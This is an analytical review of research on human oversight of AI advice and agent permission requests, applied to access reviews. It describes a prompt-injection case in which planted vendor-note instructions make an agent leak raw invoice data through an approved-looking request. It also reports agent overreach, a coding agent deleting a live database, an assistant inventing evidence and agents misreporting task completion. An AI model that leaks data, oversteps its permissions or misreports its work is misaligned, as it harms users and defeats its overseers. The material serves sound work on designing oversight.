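A person can refuse a dangerous request only if something on the screen, or in their own knowledge, reveals the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an ordinary permission prompt does not reveal it. A user asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor the summary totals only. Planted instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To spot the problem, a person has to know what the user forbade and how the agent made the file.

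### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to show people this information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and had each one judge 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions. Four groups of 20 used different screens:

- The bare prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added exact particulars, such as the file and the recipient.
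- The log screen also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done so far, in time order.
- The linked screen had the same facts as the log screen, but it connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect just above the buttons.

In the invoice case, the linked screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor if sent. The person had to decide whether this broke the instructions.

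The table gives the results out of 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests per screen. d′ measures how well people told legitimate requests from unsafe ones, and a negative c means they leaned towards approving.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 1.26 | −0.75 | 16.3 seconds |
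| Detailed prompt | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 1.45 | −0.56 | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 1.60 | −0.35 | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 1.77 | −0.19 | 33.2 seconds |

The values of d′ and c pool each group's decisions, so they are only approximate.

People became more discriminating and more cautious as the screens showed more. If their caution alone had changed, giving them the bare prompt's d′ and the linked screen's c, they would have approved about 33% of unsafe requests and 79% of legitimate ones. On the linked screen, they actually approved 24% and 86%. Caution explains most of the fall in unsafe approvals. Better discrimination explains the rest, and it also let people approve many legitimate requests that extra caution alone would have led them to block. The caution was useful in this experiment because half the requests were unsafe and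 people leaned towards approval on every screen.

The evidence is stronger for greater caution than for better discrimination. Even if we treat every decision as independent, the rise of 0.52 in d′ has a margin of error of about 0.54, while the change of 0.57 in c has a margin of about 0.27. The d′ estimate rises with each screen, as we would expect if the added facts helped, but a larger experiment might find a smaller gain.

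The results suggest that missing information is one cause of unsafe approvals. People approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see more, and twelve decisions leave little time for habituation. Part of the improvement was almost inevitable, though, because the two simpler prompts did not show the user's instructions, so people could not enforce any rules those instructions contained.

The log and linked screens contained the same facts, so comparing them shows whether arranging the evidence helps. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference. They estimate that it also saved about 5 seconds per decision, and the evidence for this is slightly stronger because the interval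 just excludes zero. The linked screen gave no advantage when the violation depended on several earlier steps, perhaps because one sentence cannot convey a long chain. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

More information also takes longer to read, and showing it is less worthwhile when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are unsafe, and people behave as they did in the experiment. Compared with the bare prompt, the linked screen would prevent about three unsafe approvals. It would also lead people to refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and, at the median times, add nearly five hours of reading. Ignoring the reading time, the linked screen would be worthwhile if an unsafe approval did more than about 19 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. A company might accept this trade-off for payments or customer data but not for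 routine tests. People who saw so few unsafe requests might also stop reading the screen.

The statements on the linked screen were always correct, so the experiment does not show what happens when one is wrong. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software that would produce the statements in practice. It recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A person who relied on the software's statements would probably approve most of the seven missed violations. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing people with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

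### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice about effort. A person can accept the AI's answer, work out an answer alone, or check the AI's answer using its explanation. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. On this theory, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing.

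Suppose that 5% of recommendations to approve access are wrong, and that each wrong approval later takes up 20 minutes of the manager's time. A check that catches every error then saves the manager one minute on average. If the check takes three minutes, the manager does better to skip it, but an explanation that shortens it to 30 seconds makes it worthwhile. Now suppose that only one wrong approval in ten takes up any of the manager's time. The average saving falls to six seconds, and hardly any explanation could make the check quick enough to be worth the manager's time, however much the organisation would gain from it.

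Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five experiments with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exits of mazes. In easy mazes, people over-relied on the AI as much with explanations as without them. In harder mazes, where finding the exit without the AI took more effort, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

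The theory may account for why explanations have so often failed. In earlier experiments that Vasconcelos and colleagues review, explanations, even those written by humans, made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. One of the tasks was reading comprehension, where studying the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In the used-car experiment, written explanations also did not clearly help people recognise errors.

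However, once an explanation has failed, it is easy to say that checking must have taken too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the effort themselves, but they used mazes, where a person can trace a suggested route and see whether it reaches the exit. A reviewer looking at an access-review screen can't check so directly whether someone's job requires a permission.

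An explanation can also make the wrong fact easy to check. If the AI says "Approve, because Phil signed in yesterday", a manager can confirm the sign-in within seconds, but the sign-in doesn't show that Phil still needs the Fresh Skin group. The manager may feel they have checked the recommendation when they have checked only the reason given for it.

### Explanations beside the evidence

In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people used an AI system to check eight factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. For each claim, they saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was right about half of the claims.

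One group received no further explanation, and another read the reasons for the verdict. A third read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed to passages in the documents that supported or contradicted the claim. Warren and colleagues expected the uncertainty explanation to reduce over-reliance by drawing attention to conflicts in the evidence.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ from these averages | People who opened every document |
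|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation detectably changed how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but people rated both kinds as more helpful than no explanation. Some found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing, which is understandable when an explanation lists reasons for and against the same verdict.

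People who read an explanation were less likely to open all the documents, but they distinguished right from wrong verdicts about as well as those who read more of them. For these claims, an explanation seems to have substituted for some of the evidence, which saves effort if the explanation describes the evidence accurately. But Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer, and so give people unjustified confidence.

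Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the AI. People reported using the documents more than anything else on the screen, and almost everyone opened some of them. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Keeping the documents on the same page probably made checking easier. But every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without them. Choosing "more research" took participants no extra work, whereas an access reviewer who wants to know more has to find the information.

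*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared explanations in work closer to access decisions. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students classified simulated security alerts with an AI's help. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 71% when they read short written reasons. They were right 78% of the time when the explanation described what would change the AI's recommendation, for example, that the alert would have lower priority if its source were not on a list of known threats. This kind of explanation gives the analyst a specific fact to check. They did best, at 82%, when they saw the AI's confidence and could open further reasons.

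These differences are weak evidence that people were better at telling right advice from wrong. Each person judged only four alerts with each kind of explanation, and nobody judged alerts without an explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also doesn't report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, so people may have accepted more advice whether or not it was right.

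### Faster checking with the same errors

A person can check an AI agent's finished work by reading its trace, a record of the steps it took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how to present these traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, searches websites and carries out tasks on them.

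People often missed small errors in the ordinary trace. One participant read that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, though the agent had added only two. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary built around citations, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks were not evenly matched across the summaries, so these figures are only suggestive.

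People who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page or skip an entry.

For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with links to the relevant parts of the trace. Each person judged four results with this new screen and four with the ordinary one, and half of the results were wrong. People were right 77% of the time with the new screen and 73% with the ordinary one. Going by the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each screen, so the small gain came entirely from accepting two more correct results.

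When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 with the ordinary one. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their mistake with the new screen, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The sample was small, so both differences are uncertain, and the interval for the time saving includes zero. An organisation that measured only speed and confidence would still have judged the new screen a success.

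The checklist may have caused some of the misplaced confidence. It put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's reasoning treated it as met, even if the agent was wrong. Hossain and colleagues instead tested screens that relied on a separate recorder of the agent's actions, not on the agent's own account. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Like Phil's sign-in date, a correct sum can reassure people about a result that is wrong for another reason.

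### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. In work with AI, researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. They include delaying the advice, showing it only on request, and requiring people to answer before they see it or to give a reason.

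In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these measures with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The 199 people in their analysis looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button, or answer alone before seeing them.

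When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. The three forcing measures did not differ reliably from one another. Forcing undid only part of the harm, since on the same meals people chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate advice, 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI at all.

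Across all the meals, people did about equally well with immediate advice (56%) and with forcing (57%). These averages imply that forcing also lowered acceptance of right suggestions, from about 72% to 67%. On that rough calculation, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people became somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, as well as more cautious. The lost right answers nearly cancelled out the errors avoided because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. The same tradeoff could be worthwhile in access work, where wrong approvals do more harm.

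Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In another experiment it cites, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI showed part of its solution than when it gave no explanation, and least when it showed the whole solution. Withholding information to make people think can therefore increase their reliance on wrong answers if they need that information to find the error.

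Forcing also makes software less pleasant to use. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often find the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. In the meal experiment, people rated the system as more complex with forcing than with immediate advice, though no more mentally demanding. A 30-second wait before each of the 84 decisions that an average reviewer faced in Groll's case study would add 42 minutes, and the reviewer could still answer email during each wait.

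Reviewers can fill in a compulsory reason box without thinking about the decision, as one access reviewer did by typing question marks into every box. Requiring a reason only for revocations can also tilt decisions towards approval. Preselected answers tilt decisions in a similar way, and Baumer and colleagues concluded that improving the overall quality of access reviews "requires more advanced means". A narrower question, such as which current project needs the access, might help more than an open box. The reviewer would at least have to think of a project, and the software could check whether it is still running.

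### Gathering evidence for the reviewer

Software can also reduce the work of checking by collecting the records that a reviewer would otherwise look up. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built to do this for a university's security operations centre, where analysts, mostly students, investigate possible attacks. For a typical alert, an analyst uses separate systems to look up the reputation of an outside internet address, find which of the university's computers contacted it, and trace that computer to its owner. The assistant runs these searches and drafts a report, but it cannot change anything in the systems it searches.

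The assistant's draft also contains a verdict and a recommended action. Six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 alerts they chose themselves. They used at least part of its text in 91% of their final reports, but agreed with its verdict in 67% and kept its recommended action in 69%. When they removed the recommendation, they typically kept nearly all of the rest.

Many of the disagreements arose because the assistant lacked information that analysts had. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same sign of a tunnel, a private connection to the outside. This sign is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices, although it looks suspicious by itself. Analysts knew that, but none of the systems the assistant searched recorded it. Similarly, a manager may know that Phil is on loan to a project when no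 personnel database records it.

In the first four weeks, analysts used the assistant on only three alerts. It reported its search results as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating the searches by hand. Banstola and colleagues then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it searched, and analysts kept at least some of these screenshots in 90% of the reports that followed. In the last four weeks, analysts used the assistant on 48% of all alerts.

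This fits the theory that people check when checking takes little effort. A language model can invent a sentence about a search result, but in this system a separate program captured the screenshots, so an analyst could look at the page without repeating the search. Other changes may also have contributed to the growth. The researchers improved the reports' layout, and many analysts wrote their own instructions for the assistant.

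Analysts did catch some of the assistant's errors. In one draft, it named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from. An invented address looks the same as a real one in a finished report, so when a model has only described the evidence, a reviewer still needs to check it against the source.

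Banstola and colleagues did not measure whether the assistant led to better decisions. Nobody independently reinvestigated the 108 alerts, so when an analyst overruled the assistant, it is unclear which was right. No comparison group handled similar alerts without the assistant. Of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed, 34 became less serious. Local knowledge could explain this pattern, but so could a habit of closing alerts. The estimated time saving of 30% to 50% is also uncertain because it relies on the analysts' own estimates of how much time they saved and how long the work takes by hand.

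LERSSE's *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap* describes an older project that applied a similar idea to access reviews. Pooya Jaferian, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, interviewed IT professionals and concluded that reviewers need to know about a person's job, access rights and the history of the access policy. In experiments, Jaferian's interface made reviews more efficient than two existing designs did in most scenarios.

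For Phil, such a screen could show who added him to the Fresh Skin group and why, whether that project is still running, and what the group's members can open. Each fact could link to the original record. The approval-screen experiment suggests these facts might help the reviewer more than a paragraph arguing for removing him.

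## How the decision is organised

Besides changing the screen, an organisation can change who decides, when they see the recommendation and which cases reach them. Researchers have tested standing rules and automatic screening on permission requests from an AI agent. The evidence on the other arrangements comes mostly from medicine, mock criminal cases and laboratory tasks, so applying it to access reviews requires extrapolating.

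### Answering before seeing the advice

A manager who sees "approve" beside Phil's name may look for reasons to agree. If the software hides its recommendation until the manager has answered, the manager has to start from the evidence. But the manager may then cling to that first answer and ignore good advice.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

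Those eight did keep nearly all their first answers, revising only 70 of 10,560. That is equal to about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. The next table covers the findings on which experts usually agree, where it is clearest whether the AI was right.

| Order | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | d′ from these averages | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
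| AI's assessment shown with the image | 96% | 38% | 2.06 | −0.72 |
| Own diagnosis first | 94% | 34% | 1.97 | −0.57 |

Answering first seems to have made the radiologists less inclined to accept the AI's answer, but no better at telling when it was wrong. With so few participants, even the shift in acceptance is uncertain. Across all findings, the order mattered mainly for non-critical ones. When the AI reported a non-critical finding, 76% of diagnoses agreed with it if its assessment came with the image and 65% if it came afterwards. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists already took enough care over them. Answering first did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

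Yin and colleagues got a more encouraging result with physicians in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025). Physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice were the most accurate, and those without AI were the least accurate. The physicians who answered first were also better at distinguishing correct from incorrect advice than those who saw it alongside the patient's information. The researchers, who had asked the physicians to think aloud, attribute the improvement to their reading that information more thoroughly and paying closer attention to the AI's reasoning. The radiologists saw only a percentage and a red marker, with no reasoning to examine, which may be why they gained less.

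In a third study, people showed no tendency to stick to their answers. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements from three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly.

Early advice helped on the first two cases, which 35% of people judged correctly before seeing the AI's assessments, compared with 63% afterwards. But on the third case, 66% of people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who had.

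The people who judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment of the third case and could confirm or change their answer. The share who answered correctly fell from 66% to 43%, which was not reliably better than the other group's 34% at the same step. Of these 74 people, only 10 gave the AI's answer and 32 chose "medium", so the wrong advice mostly made people unsure. Uncertainty alone could do harm in an access review, where a "Don't know" can leave the access in place.

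The order also matters when the AI only summarises the evidence. According to *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. When the summaries came afterwards, people often did not revise their opinion.

Recording a decision before seeing the AI's advice tends to weaken the AI's influence, but it helps reviewers tell good advice from bad only in some settings. It should help most when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't, such as that an employee is on loan to a project. A manager who approves everything out of habit would record "approve" first, and might then stick with that answer when the software rightly recommends removing access.

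### A second person to settle disagreements

Berger and colleagues propose an arrangement in which nobody has to judge advice:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without AI advice.

They call this the hybrid confirmation tree and compared it with giving the AI's answer to one person as advice. They took the ten datasets mentioned earlier, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, and combined the AI's answers with every possible pair of answers that people had given without AI. They did not run the method with live participants, and none of the datasets involved access to computer systems.

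The second-person arrangement was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It did better in all ten datasets, though in one the difference was negligible. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

The difference arises when the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in about a third of cases.

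| In a disagreement | One person, given advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer wins when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| AI's answer wins when it is wrong | 20% | 53% |
| d′ from these averages | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| c | 0.63 | −0.31 |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. In five of the original studies, people had judged the cases alone before seeing the advice, so some of this reluctance may be the same clinging to a first answer that Fogliato and colleagues observed.

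Even without seeing the AI's answers, the second person rejected only 47% of the wrong ones, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The two arrangements had almost the same d′, so the second person barely helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Mainly, the AI's answer was adopted much more often, which raised accuracy because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

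### What the signal detection model predicts

Berger and colleagues also built a model to predict when each arrangement does better. In the model, p is each person's accuracy and q is the AI's accuracy. When people disagree with the AI's advice at first, h is the share of right advice they then accept, and f is the share of wrong advice they then accept.

accuracy with a second person = pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

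accuracy with advice = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − f) + (1 − p)qh

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right.

Suppose people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other. Both are right in 64% of cases, only the person in 16% and only the AI in another 16%. If a second person settles 80% of these disagreements correctly, accuracy is 89.6%. If people instead receive the AI's advice and accept 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, accuracy is 82.2%. One way for them to reach 89.6% is to accept 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. That requires a d′ of about 1.7, roughly four times what the averages from the ten datasets imply.

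People can sometimes catch up just by accepting more advice. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so a second person was a poor judge of who was right. Berger and colleagues also compared their arrangement with advice that came with explanations. Their arrangement was more accurate in 11 of 16 sets of conditions, about equal in two and worse in three, all from the hotel reviews.

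The model correctly predicted which arrangement would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. But it overestimates how useful a second person is, because it wrongly assumes that people and the AI err independently. In the ten datasets, a second person was right in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right and in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

### When a second person is worth the cost

The second person has to decide 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. (The lowest figure in the main results is 22%, but a supplementary table includes a dataset at 20%.) At those rates, the company in Groll's case study would need a second reviewer for about 14,000 to 35,000 of its 71,464 decisions.

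The choice of second person also matters. When the second person was a high performer, accuracy was 17 points higher than with advice if the first person was a low performer, and 5.6 points higher if the first was also a high performer. When the second person was a low performer, the arrangement did slightly worse than advice. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest reserving senior staff for disagreements. In an access review, the second person would also need to know what the employee does, which may rule out a central security team.

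Accuracy weights all errors equally, which hides a trade-off here. At the average rates, 1,000 cases would include about 210 disagreements in which the AI is right and 130 in which it is wrong. With a second person, the AI's answer would be accepted in about 78 more cases where it is right, and 43 more where it is wrong, than with advice. Using a second person is therefore worse than advice if wrongly accepting the AI's answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it.

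The harm could easily exceed that ratio for recommendations to approve access, but probably not for recommendations to deny it. This suggests using a second person when the software recommends removing access and the manager wants to keep it. When the software recommends approval and the manager wants to revoke access, it may be better to let the revocation stand and give the employee an easy way to appeal. Both suggestions depend on the average rates holding for each kind of recommendation, which nobody has measured in access work. There is some reason for optimism, because the arrangement found more of the positive cases, such as cancers, in every dataset.

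A second person also can't correct an error that the first person and the AI share, such as when the first person approves access out of habit and the AI wrongly recommends approving it.

### Standing rules for an AI agent

A user can also decide in advance, with a rule such as "never delete anything". Yan compared such rules with two other arrangements in August 2026. The analysis covers 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in one day, including sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and writing up a travel plan.

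Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the assistant asked to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet. People supervised it in one of three ways:

- With case-by-case approval, they allowed or denied every action.
- With screening, a language model let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.
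- With standing rules, they first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

| | Case by case | Screening | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
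| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the action and its position in the day, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than screening, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People allowed nearly all the necessary actions under every arrangement.

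The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions open. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. People approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so much overreach. When a prompt for overreach appeared, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who were asked to approve every action. Selection could explain part of this gap, because the most cautious people chose "never" and so did not see some of the prompts. But even counting everything that "never" stopped, people with standing rules blocked only 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for people who were asked about every action. People may have felt that their rules had already dealt with anything serious, though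 the study did not test this.

Participants also did not always stick to their earlier preferences. Before the simulated day, they had said how the assistant should handle similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later chose an "ask" rule and then received the prompt. Participants approved 24 of those requests.

Yan did not assign all participants at random. After a first stage of random assignment, Yan recruited more people only for the standing-rules group, because it was small. The later recruits do not explain the result, since among the 94 people from the random stage, those with standing rules still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those with case-by-case approval. They also completed about 4 points more of the necessary actions. However, only 16 of the 94 had standing rules. These figures give a d′ of roughly 1.8 with case-by-case approval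 and 1.6 with standing rules, and a c of about −0.7 and −1.2. The rules seem mostly to have made people more willing to approve any request.

The label "overreach" is open to dispute because it covers any action nobody had asked for, including harmless or welcome ones. For example, many travellers would appreciate a call to the airport to confirm their flight, and 88% of people with case-by-case approval allowed it. Excluding that call, people approved 32% of overreach prompts with case-by-case approval and 61% with standing rules, so the gap does not depend on the call. Some people may also have wanted the $12 travel insurance, especially as the money was imaginary.

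More decisive rules could work better in some categories. Both requests to read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the tasks, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. In the other categories, "never" would also have blocked something useful, such as the ride to the airport. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient but asking about new ones.

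Decisive rules have their own risks. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and that products offer no principled way to narrow them again. They cite a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database that an overly broad configuration had let it write to during development work.

Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a separate tool that sorts an agent's functions into categories based on their descriptions. In a simulated test of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the functions it should have blocked. The 113 participants used fixed categories, so this problem did not affect their results.

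### Sending only risky cases to people

In Yan's experiment, screening removed almost half the prompts and still showed people all the overreach. But people did not judge the remaining requests more strictly. They approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% when every action needed their approval. This is a little surprising, because seven of the ten remaining requests were overreach, and people usually become more watchful when what they are looking for is common. However, the session was short, so screening had little fatigue to relieve.

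Routing depends on the software correctly identifying which cases are risky. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined how people used an AI's two most likely answers. In tests of deceptive behaviour, people often caught malicious intentions that the AI had missed, so they helped most where the AI was confident but wrong. If the software sends people only the cases where its confidence is low, they will never see those errors.

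This example uses the same two invented reviewers as the earlier one, and a wrong approval is again 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 approvals, 50 of them wrong, and sends a person only the 100 it rates riskiest, which include 30 of the errors.

| Reviewer | Cost when reviewing all 1,000 | Cost when reviewing only the riskiest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A (accepts 98% of right and 86% of wrong advice) | 879 | 917 |
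| B (accepts 90% of right and 40% of wrong advice) | 495 | 647 |

Routing saves nine tenths of the work but makes both reviewers' results worse, because 20 errors pass unseen. If the extra time per case made A as good a reviewer as B, the cost would fall from 879 to 647. Routing is a good idea if people judge cases much better when they see fewer of them, or if the software catches far more errors than people do. The second condition may hold for agents' commands, since Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the planted dangerous ones. For access reviews, there is little evidence for either condition.

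An organisation that routes some cases for review should still have someone check a random sample of the rest. Otherwise it cannot tell how many errors the software lets through, which was also the problem with closing "safe" emails unread. If a careful check of 300 randomly chosen unrouted approvals finds no errors, the error rate among all unrouted approvals is probably below about 1%.

### Feedback and planted cases

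An organisation could audit a sample of approvals against what each job requires and tell reviewers which ones were wrong, to make up for the lack of complaints about wrong approvals. The experiments on an assistant's track record suggest that this feedback would help people stop trusting a poor source, but that learning a reliable source had been right would make them more likely to accept its next mistake. Constant feedback also made people miss more targets when the targets were rare. Giving reviewers a list of their mistaken approvals might therefore work better than giving them feedback after every decision, though none of these experiments tested this on access reviewers.

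Advice itself can act as feedback. In three experiments by Schultze and colleagues, good advice on some distances made people's first estimates of other distances more accurate, even if they had no information about the advisor's accuracy. The researchers suggest that people notice when their own estimates are regularly too high or too low. This is another reason for managers to record their own answer before seeing the software's, so that they can compare the two.

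People can learn to make an AI's mistakes in the same way. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for one kind of pattern. The table shows how often people misclassified that kind.

| Group | With the AI's recommendations | Afterwards, without them |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
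| AI, with a warning that it could be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warning hardly helped while the recommendations were on the screen, but people who received it repeated fewer of the errors in their later work. Training that only tells access reviewers that the software makes mistakes may also do little while they are deciding.

Planted cases could give reviewers practice instead of a general warning. The system would insert a wrong recommendation and tell the reviewer at once if they accepted it. The visual-search experiments described earlier gave mixed results, and the clearest benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. This suggests that access reviews should include several kinds of planted error, such as those involving an employee who has changed jobs or a supplier whose contract has ended. The planted cases should also include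 unusual but legitimate permissions, so that reviewers don't learn to refuse whatever looks odd.

### Smaller batches

The closest evidence for giving people fewer decisions at a time is Anthropic's experiment, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Fatigue may not be the cause, though, and testers missed most dangerous commands even early on.

Evidence from medical practice offers some support. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study of three hospital departments, in two of which radiologists stopped using an AI's recommendations because evaluating them was too burdensome. They also cite research showing that doctors accept fewer computer recommendations when they receive a great many. Overloaded doctors dismissed the advice, whereas an overloaded access reviewer would probably approve, but both choose whatever lets them move on.

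An organisation could test this cheaply by splitting a quarterly review of 84 permissions into four sets of 21 for some managers, leaving it whole for others, and planting the same errors in both versions. Smaller sets mean more reminders and interruptions, and a manager who ignores the reminders until the deadline will still face all 84 permissions at once.
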